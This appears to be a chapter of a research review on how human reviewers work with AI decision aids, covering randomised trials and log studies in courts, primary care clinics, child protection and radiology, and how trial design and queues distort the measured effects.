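The radiologists could not see why the AI had given a particular number. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that quotes its evidence. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never responded. Court staff in Los Angeles check up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt cases, with about four minutes for each.

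After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students checked real debt cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the date of the last payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI, which recommended an answer for each requirement and linked it to passages in the case file. Each case had a ten-minute limit, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

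Students with the AI were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and they spent 26% less time on each requirement. Accuracy improved most on points that required searching through pages of evidence. Errors about the balance of the debt, for example, fell by 62%. Students with the AI also caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted a few on points that students working alone got right.

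Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The date of the last payment was defective in 32 of 204 reviews. Judging from the figures, students working alone missed 3 of these defects and wrongly objected in about 42 other reviews, while students with the AI missed 1 and wrongly objected in about 23. Of the 11 defects serious enough to defeat the whole claim, students caught 9 with the AI and 8 without it, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

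The court, by contrast, objects too rarely. It approved all 92 requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that 6 should have failed outright. A tool that mainly stops people objecting too often would therefore do little for the court. It might help court staff find defects they now miss, as Worledge and colleagues hope, but the students were too suspicious from the start to show whether it would.

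The ten-minute limit also did not reproduce the time pressure in the court. The reported times work out at about 5.8 minutes a case without the AI and 4.3 minutes with it, so the average student finished well inside the limit. Even with the AI, students were slightly slower than the court's average. A four-minute limit might have widened the difference in accuracy, because students working alone would have run out of time on the long files.

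Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants are most useful where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. That would explain why these students improved in both speed and accuracy while the radiologists improved in neither. But the two experiments also differ in the task, the AI and the participants' expertise. Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without its quotations, so the quotations may have contributed less to the students' gains than they seem to have.

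### Consequences, colleagues, tenure and backlogs

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign who sees the AI's advice, so they can separate its effect from differences between people and cases. Operating records seldom allow this. However, the experiments leave out several conditions of real work that could change how carefully people check.

People may take less care in an experiment, where their answers have no real consequences, but how much less probably varies with the work. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Those participants were doing a familiar job, most of them for pay, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. Anthropic reports no such comparison for its testers, whose own code was not at risk. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a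 less reliable guide to behaviour at work than the radiologists' results.

Participants also worked alone, and Snyder and colleagues told theirs not to talk to one another. In a real team, one person who notices a fault can warn the rest. If each member of a team of twenty independently had the same 12.5% chance of speaking up as the physicians in the heart-sound study, there would be a 93% chance that at least one would speak up. But colleagues can also make things worse, for instance when a newcomer learns from them that nobody reads the prompts.

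None of these experiments ran long enough to detect changes in reviewers' behaviour over months or years. Snyder and colleagues' participants served customers for 25 minutes, and the law students' session lasted four hours. Yu and colleagues could not examine whether radiologists learned to use the AI better over time. Using hospital records, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that radiologists rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year.

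Backlogs are the hardest condition to reproduce, because they depend on what happened the day before. In the joke experiment, any customers still in line at the end of a five-minute round disappeared, and the next round started with new ones. A review team that ends the day with 400 cases waiting still has them the next morning, along with any mistakes to fix from approvals it rushed.

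## Trials in clinics, child protection and courts

In a field trial, staff at a working service decide real cases, some with the AI's help and some without. The trial therefore includes the consequences, colleagues and backlogs that laboratory experiments leave out.

### What a trial in a live service compares

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which cases or staff get the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. They usually compare everyone assigned to each group, including cases where staff had the AI but ignored it. This intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of making the AI available.

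That effect depends on the staff and the workflow as well as the AI. Suppose an AI's advice prevents an error in 10% of the cases where staff read it, and they read it in half of their cases. In the trial, the AI will prevent errors in 5% of cases. Advice that is half as useful but that staff always read would give the same result. An organisation therefore couldn't tell from the trial's main result whether it needed to get staff to read the advice or to find a better model.

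### An AI that checks clinicians

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work, and the clinicians decide whether to accept its advice. Most of them are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red for a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything.

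*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, 57 in all, and the other 49 worked without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from.

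| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the first month |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. After the first month, the figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the AI and 57% without it.

Penda could tell that clinicians were ignoring many alerts because it ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the group without access, checking their notes and logging the results without showing the clinicians any alerts. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Clinicians who saw the alerts did little better than those who did not, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good.

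When managers watched clinicians at work, they saw that the software often responded too slowly to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Managers coached them to write during the visit, when they could still act on an alert. At each clinic, a respected colleague helped others use the tool, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the group without access.

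The larger reductions in most errors after the first month suggest that these changes helped. But Penda made the changes together, so the study can't show which ones helped or how much clinicians would have improved with practice alone. The estimates are also uncertain. For treatment errors, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction in the first month, and from a 7% to an 18% reduction afterwards.

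### Avoiding an alert before it appears

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the group without access it stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians had adapted to the tool, since what they wrote before getting any AI advice on a visit had changed.

Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned which entries prevent an alert. Penda had set the tool to show red if vital signs were missing. Measuring a patient's temperature improves care, but a clinician might add a phrase only to avoid an alert, much as a claimant learns which words avoid a query. The managers' rankings gave clinicians another reason to clear alerts, whether or not they agreed with the advice.

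Treatment errors could remain after an alert was cleared. The physicians found them in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red and in 34% of those where it was green. This suggests that the alerts identified riskier visits, but many errors went undetected.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error). They didn't know which clinicians had the AI, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one. More seriously, the physicians judged care from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement could be in the notes alone. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

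### Whether patients did better

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, and only 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, examined patients' outcomes more thoroughly. The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients and lost very few before the 14-day follow-up. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

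Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group but 9% in the other group.

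The trial's best estimate was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so it did not show that the tool prevented failures but could not rule out a modest benefit. This is compatible with the earlier study. If every treatment failure came from a wrong diagnosis, and the AI prevented 16% of them, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17, which is within the trial's range. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a substantial reduction in errors might have little effect on the number of treatment failures.

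As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' choice was justified only 28% of the time.

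The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, whereas Penda's managers had worked hard to encourage its use in the earlier study. With the same coaching and rankings, the trial might have found a larger benefit. The two groups may also have been more alike than the researchers intended. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned, and a software error briefly gave the tool to some who should not have had it. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may already have learned from it.

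Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A newer model might give better advice, but the results on red alerts suggest that clinicians would not always act on it.

### Choosing which families to visit

Child protection agencies in the United States receive more reports of possible abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to go through new reports, and they send an investigator to about 30% of families.

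The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place them in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The social workers therefore always had important information that the algorithm lacked, and their training stressed this. For instance, state law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has a low score.

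Grimon and Mills randomised whole households and kept a family in the same group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children in the algorithm group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in an earlier abstract.

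The trial produced encouraging but inconclusive evidence that children benefited. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a barely statistically significant result. If the algorithm helped only in the 73% of cases where teams recorded the score, the effect in those cases was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05/0.73). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but not the method of combining them. Several other methods gave similar results.

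The teams seem to have chosen better among the families they saw, although the total number of investigations hardly changed and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the algorithm group, compared with 6% in the other group. Children whom the teams decided not to visit also had slightly less harm recorded afterwards, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

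Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation, as they mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. Almost all of the benefit came in complex cases. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in the half of cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, and did not change in the rest. The pattern was similar for long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. These children also had more harm recorded without the algorithm, so there was more harm for a better decision to prevent.

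### Different uses of similar scores

Supervisors used a score differently in another randomised trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave some supervisors in Northampton County the score alongside the usual case records. For children at the highest predicted risk, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services. Placements and services changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

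Both trials found some evidence that children were safer, and neither found that the algorithm widened racial disparities. Grimon and Mills had only 170 Black children in their sample, so their results on race are very uncertain. The trials differ most clearly in how staff responded to high scores, which led to more intervention in Northampton but not to more investigations in Colorado. This may be because many of the Colorado children with high scores had had a recent investigation, so another might have achieved little.

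The outcomes also differ. Baron and colleagues found fewer new reports of maltreatment, while Grimon and Mills found no significant change in reports but fewer signs of harm in hospital records. New reports depend on who sees the child and whether they call the agency. Children in foster care live with different adults, so fewer reports after more placements could mean that children are safer, that different people are in a position to report problems, or both.

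*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts from a third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado. In the transcripts, teams discuss 207 referrals, some with access to a risk score and some without. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle of the range unhelpful. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, teams usually explained why the algorithm must have missed something. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score.

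The caseworkers often had good reasons for their doubts, since this algorithm did not use the new allegation either. But they looked at the score only after their initial discussion, when they had usually formed a view. Cognitive forcing could likewise lead people to ignore good advice. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team heard the allegation, checked the score and then discussed the case, so the score may have had more influence on the discussion. The two counties differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the order mattered.

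### Deciding how many radiologists read a scan

In breast screening, an AI can be used to set how much human review a case gets, rather than to advise on what the scan shows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists read each scan in the ordinary procedure, while in the AI group a risk score determined whether one or two did.

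Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers, called interval cancers, between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI increased detection at screening by more than it reduced interval cancers (those found between screenings). For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, about 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. In an AI group of the same size, about 95 would be found at screening and 23 between screenings, which is 21 more at screening but only 3 fewer afterwards. Because the groups were randomly assigned, they should have started with similar numbers of tumours. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared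 at a later screening, after the trial's follow-up, or never. Finding them earlier may save lives, but the detection rate alone can't show how many.

The workload result is easier to interpret. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer. If every scan in the ordinary group needed two readings, this would mean about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so only about one scan in eight would have needed a second reader. If each reading took as long as before, the same reduction would lower a team's utilisation from 83% to 47% and its congestion factor from 5 to 0.9.

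The trial compared the complete procedure with two ordinary readings, so it can't separate the benefit of giving high-risk scans a second reader from any help the AI gave radiologists as they read. A screening service that used the risk score differently could therefore get a different result.

### A pretrial score and one judge

Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment is a score that helps judges estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Imai and colleagues studied it in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), only one judge took part. The judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones.

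Eiermann and colleagues count this trial among the studies in which risk scores had uneven, unexpectedly modest or statistically insignificant effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on courts more widely and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this improves or worsens decisions.

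The scores' limited accuracy is one possible explanation, but probably not the whole one. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend, for example, than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The Colorado child protection algorithm did only slightly better, at 0.76, yet it seems to have improved decisions. The social workers using it discussed each case as a team, and they used the score to help them understand a family's history rather than to choose a decision directly.

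### When a trial changes how people respond

Raji and Liu identify a problem with showing a score in only some of a judge's cases. A judge sees many cases in turn, and experience with the score in one can affect the next. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case has no effect on any other, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

Let J be the probability that a judge follows the score's recommendation when it differs from what they would have decided alone. Raji and Liu propose several ways in which J could depend on the judge's experience so far:

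- **Exposure.** J rises with the share of cases in which the judge has seen a score, because people like to follow a consistent routine.
- **Capacity.** J falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings, because they can act on only so many.
- **Trust.** J falls as the judge sees more of the score's mistakes.

Showing the score in every case instead of half of them would double all three kinds of experience. For exposure, suppose that J equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of cases with a score. For capacity, suppose that J equals 0.8 minus the share of all cases in which the judge sees a high-risk warning, and that 40% of defendants are high risk.

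| What affects the judge | J if half of cases have a score | J if all cases have a score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 50% | 80% |
| Capacity | 60% | 40% |

The trial underestimates how much the judge would follow the score in full use if exposure matters most, and overestimates it if capacity matters most. For example, a judge who ignores scores until they appear in more than 60% of cases would show no response in a trial that covered half of cases, but might follow every recommendation if the court adopted the score fully.

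Raji and Liu base these mechanisms on research in psychology and on alert fatigue, and do not measure them in judges. The direction and size of the error in the Wisconsin trial are therefore unknown. The trial had only one judge, who saw the score in half of cases throughout, so it can't be used to determine how the response would change with exposure.

People can also apply what they learn from an AI to cases where they don't use it. Over time, the decisions Penda's clinicians made before seeing any alerts triggered fewer red ones. If each clinician had used the tool for alternate patients, the patients seen without it would also have benefited from what the clinician had learned, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients for this reason.

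### When cases share a queue

Cases can affect one another even if nobody changes how they decide. Suppose one reviewer in the invented example has their own queue and is busy 83% of the time. Reviews take 3 minutes on average, and cases wait 15 minutes. An AI summary cuts the average review to 2 minutes, and a trial gives the summary to a random half of cases.

| Cases with an AI summary | Average review time | Utilisation | Average wait |
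|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | 83% | 15 minutes |
| Half | 2.5 minutes | 69% | 5.9 minutes |
| All | 2 minutes | 56% | 2.5 minutes |

In the trial, cases with and without a summary join the same queue, so both wait 5.9 minutes on average. The researchers would find no difference in waiting time, although the AI had cut everyone's wait by nine minutes. They would correctly find that reviews with a summary took a minute less, but that saving understates the benefit because it leaves out the shorter wait.

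A trial can also make a useless system look good. Suppose the AI doesn't shorten reviews but moves its half of the cases to the front of the queue. By standard queueing theory, those cases would wait about 4 minutes and the others about 26. The trial would show a saving of more than 20 minutes, but the average wait would still be 15. If the organisation then gave every case the same priority, the saving would disappear.

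Investigators' time is often scarce in child protection. If a score persuades a team to visit one family, the team may have no one left to visit another, perhaps one in the group without scores. The comparison group would then be worse off, and the trial would exaggerate the algorithm's benefit. Grimon and Mills checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had them. They found no significant sign of this, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. The total number of investigations didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but the scores could still have affected decisions about the other families.

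### Randomising people, teams or periods

Trials can reduce these problems by randomising larger units than single cases. Raji and Liu point to a two-level design for testing whether a judge's response depends on how often they see a score. Researchers randomly assign each judge a share of cases to see with a score, such as 25%, 50% or 100%, then randomly choose which of that judge's cases have one. Comparing judges with different shares shows how the response changes with exposure. This requires many judges, because with only a few, the differences between them could hide the effect.

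Randomising whole teams with separate queues and staff stops cases with the AI from changing the wait for cases without it, but researchers still have to prevent cases from moving between teams. Grimon and Mills note that the Douglas County trial randomised teams by the day, so a family reported again could fall into a different group the next time. They avoided this by keeping each household in one group, but their two groups shared social workers, so cases in one group could still affect cases in the other.

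Larger units also make a trial less precise, because cases in the same unit tend to resemble one another. The equivalent number of individually randomised cases is usually estimated by dividing the total by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of cases per unit and r is the correlation between cases in the same unit. Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 91 each. If r were 0.01, their trial would be as informative as one that randomised about 4,900 patients individually. Randomising the 16 clinics instead, with the same r, would reduce this to about 1,400. The trial was already too small to detect a modest benefit, so randomising clinics would have required many more clinics.

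Researchers can also turn the AI on and off for a whole service, using it on randomly chosen days or weeks. Every case in the queue then gets the same treatment, and researchers can compare the service's results with and without the AI. A backlog from a week without the AI would still delay cases in the next week, so researchers should leave out the first few days after each switch or wait until the queue has cleared.

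The timing of access to a score also has to be random. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county where a technical limitation made a child protection score available in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. They found modest effects, but reports discussed in the morning could differ in other ways from those discussed in the afternoon. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the algorithm in Grimon and Mills's trial.

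Alternating periods work best when the main concern is a shared queue. They work badly when staff learn from the AI, because a clinician who learns to check vital signs during a week with the AI will still check them the next week without it. If a system is likely to change both the queue and how staff work, it is safer to randomise whole clinics or offices and recruit enough of them to make up for the lost precision.

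## Records of waiting, overrides and disagreement in deployed systems

Most services that use AI never run a trial, but they log when each case arrived, what the AI recommended, who reviewed the case and what that person decided. These records cover years of real work and cost little to collect. However, nobody assigned the AI at random, so two groups of cases in a log may differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

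### Finding cause and effect in a log

The simplest method compares a service before and after it adopts an AI. This assumes that nothing else important changed at about the same time. If a hospital installs an AI in the month it hires two radiologists, its records can't show whether the AI or the new staff shortened the wait. Researchers can add a comparison group that never got the AI, but they must then assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

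A software fault can reveal how much reviewers depend on a system. If the software shows some reviewers a wrong score, researchers can compare those cases with ones where the score was right. It would be unethical to run this experiment on purpose. The comparison assumes that the fault was unrelated to the characteristics of the cases.

Many organisations assign each case to the next reviewer on a rota, so researchers can also compare strict and lenient reviewers, who receive similar cases on average. Suppose one of each gets 1,000 cases. The strict reviewer stops 300, and 40 of the 700 let through prove harmful. The lenient reviewer stops 200, and 64 of the 800 let through prove harmful. The strict reviewer's 100 extra stops therefore prevented about 24 harmful cases, so roughly 24% of the cases that only the strict reviewer would stop were harmful. Researchers can make this estimate from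 the log without knowing how any individual stopped case would have turned out.

Near-random assignment needs three assumptions. The rota must assign cases without regard to their content, and the reviewer must affect the outcome only through the decision to stop or pass the case. The strict reviewer must also stop every case that the lenient one would have stopped, which is doubtful. In the invented example, two equally strict reviewers disagreed on 21% of referred cases. If each reviewer stops some cases that the other would pass, the 24 is a net figure and does not describe any particular 100 cases.

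Chance can also determine which cases get the AI's advice. The child protection teams in Haim and Vaithianathan's study had a risk score only in the mornings. Morning teams sent 48% of referrals for further assessment and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The sessions dealt with different mixes of allegations and reporters, so this gap doesn't measure the tool's effect. The county's timestamps were also too unreliable to show whether morning teams had already been stricter before the tool arrived. After adjusting for such differences, Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams with the score took up fewer low-risk referrals and no more high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, although staff consulted the score more often.

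They also compared referrals just above and just below the scores at which the colour on the screen changed. Predicted risk is almost the same on either side of the line between orange ("high" risk) and red ("very high" risk), so a jump in investigations there would suggest that staff were reacting to the colour. Investigations did jump at that line. However, most of the other lines had no effect, and at one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell when the label changed to a higher risk, so the jump at red could be chance.

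### Moving urgent scans up the list

Radiologists often read scans in the order they arrive. An AI can check each scan first and move suspicious ones to the top of the list. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report the largest randomised trial of this idea, called LungIMPACT. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English NHS trusts. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, the researchers randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage or routine care. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, gives these median times:

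| From X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Fast-tracked CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came sooner, but the differences in the time to a CT scan and to diagnosis were not statistically significant. Patients also started treatment at about the same time and had cancers at similar stages.

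Faster reporting could do little to speed up diagnosis. Even if all 13 hours saved in reporting had come off the time to diagnosis, patients would have waited about 45.5 days instead of 46. Most of the delay came after the report, while patients waited for a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 scans in the trial met it. The researchers recommend that an AI alert automatically trigger the next steps, such as booking the CT scan, before the patient leaves the department.

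The 13 hours may be an overestimate. The median wait was 47 hours, so X-rays from AI days and ordinary days must often have been waiting at the same time. If they shared a list, flagged X-rays from AI days would have delayed those from ordinary days.

AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported more encouraging interim results from the trial. Patients waited 27 days for a CT scan with AI and 32 without, a statistically significant difference. That difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. The researchers concluded that hospitals using AI on chest X-rays in this setting should not use it to reorder the list, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

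Prioritisation helps more when minutes matter and a team is ready to act. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. It also cites a system for finding blocked brain arteries, which cause strokes. Its use was associated with alerting the treatment team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure to clear the artery 23 minutes sooner. The earlier alerts seem to have brought treatment forward by about the same amount, unlike in LungIMPACT.

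The evidence that stroke patients recover better is weaker. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software and Its Impact* pools studies of patients treated before and after hospitals adopted one such system, and its results are compatible with either a large benefit or none. Patients were 31% more likely to be living independently after 90 days, but the confidence interval ran from 3% less likely to 75% more likely. Deaths were 28% lower, with an interval from 63% lower to 41% higher. Length of stay did not change significantly.

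Before-and-after studies of bleeding in the brain have found shorter hospital stays after AI was introduced. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection and volume* describes one hospital where patients with a bleed stayed 10.92 days on average before the AI and 9.62 days afterwards. Many other things can shorten a stay by a day, including new discharge rules or milder cases. The study also recorded stays for patients with hip fractures, whom faster detection of a bleed should not help, so a similar fall among them would point to a cause other than the AI.

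*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger time savings and gives separate times for urgent and normal scans. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later they read the same X-rays again, sorted by an AI that also drafted the reports.

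| AI's rating | Average time to report, without AI | Average time to report, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 711 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Urgent | 926 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 897 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Normal | 826 minutes | 88 minutes |

Reordering a list cannot make every category faster. The last column shows the effect of the new order, with critical scans ready 46 minutes before normal ones. Most of the remaining time saved must have come from other changes. The drafting tool cut the median time spent on a report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the radiologists had seen the X-rays before. Times were measured from the start of a reading session, so none of these figures is the time a patient waited. An average of more than 14 hours for two-minute reports also suggests that the first session's timing included periods when the radiologists were doing other things.

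The radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that the AI rated normal. Across all cases, they removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings in 47% but added a finding it had missed in only 3%. Sridharan and colleagues measured speed and not accuracy, so the study cannot show whether 12 seconds was long enough to notice a tumour the AI had missed.

### Fewer hours for each patent application

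Patent offices provide evidence on how reviewers work with less time, although no AI is involved. An examiner searches for earlier inventions and decides whether an application deserves a patent. Naito cites research on promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

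The fall in the average quality of promoted examiners' patents suggests that they had not become better at recognising good applications, which the higher grant rate alone could have meant. Greater experience is also an unlikely explanation for the fall, because it should have improved their work.

Using promotions in this way has an advantage over comparing busy and quiet weeks, because a promotion changes the time allowance without changing what applicants send in. The comparison still assumes that promotion affects decisions only through the time allowance. If promoted examiners also had less supervision or took on different applications, those changes could explain some of the effect.

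The finding supports the prediction of Bartolucci and Vivo's model that reviewers with less time let more errors through. But whether less time leads to more approvals or more refusals probably depends on which decision takes more work. A patent examiner needs to find grounds for refusing an application, so less searching tends to produce more grants. In a benefits office where staff must gather evidence before approving a claim, the same cut in hours might produce more refusals.

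### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for calls to its child welfare hotline. Call workers, who decide whether to send someone to investigate, saw a score from 1 to 20 based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the predicted risk of a foster placement was 18 or more for any child, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and closing it required a supervisor's approval.

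The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history were missing from the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the correct ones with those call workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

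Call workers who were shown a wrong score often still made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

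The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. At lower scores, they treated families with an inflated score much like those with an accurate one.

The call workers could have produced this pattern without noticing a fault. They could open the family's records themselves, which still showed the correct history, and they could have relied on those records and ignored the score.

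There is some evidence that staff did not ignore the tool. The overall share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards among families whose correct score made investigation mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool because they found no change in policy or in the types of call.

The fault makes that explanation less certain. After the launch, call workers investigated about the same share of these high-risk families whether the screen showed a high score or a low one. If high scores had caused the rise, families wrongly given low scores should have been investigated less often. The fault may not have affected families at random. A false zero changes a score only if the family has something on record, and workers may always have been inclined to investigate families with long records. Or training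 or extra attention around the launch may have changed how workers treated every family.

Conditions also made it easier for these call workers to catch errors. They had learned to make decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might rely on it more. They could also check the records for the information that the system got wrong, which would not have helped if the records themselves had been wrong.

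In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the decisions people made with the tool than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Introducing the tool did not change the existing disparities.

### When overrides add information and when they add error

An override can improve a decision if the reviewer has relevant information that the AI lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what influences judges beyond a risk score into relevant facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. Overrides should improve decisions when they are based on relevant facts and worsen them when they are based on noise. A log that records only the score and the decision doesn't show which of these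 an override was based on.

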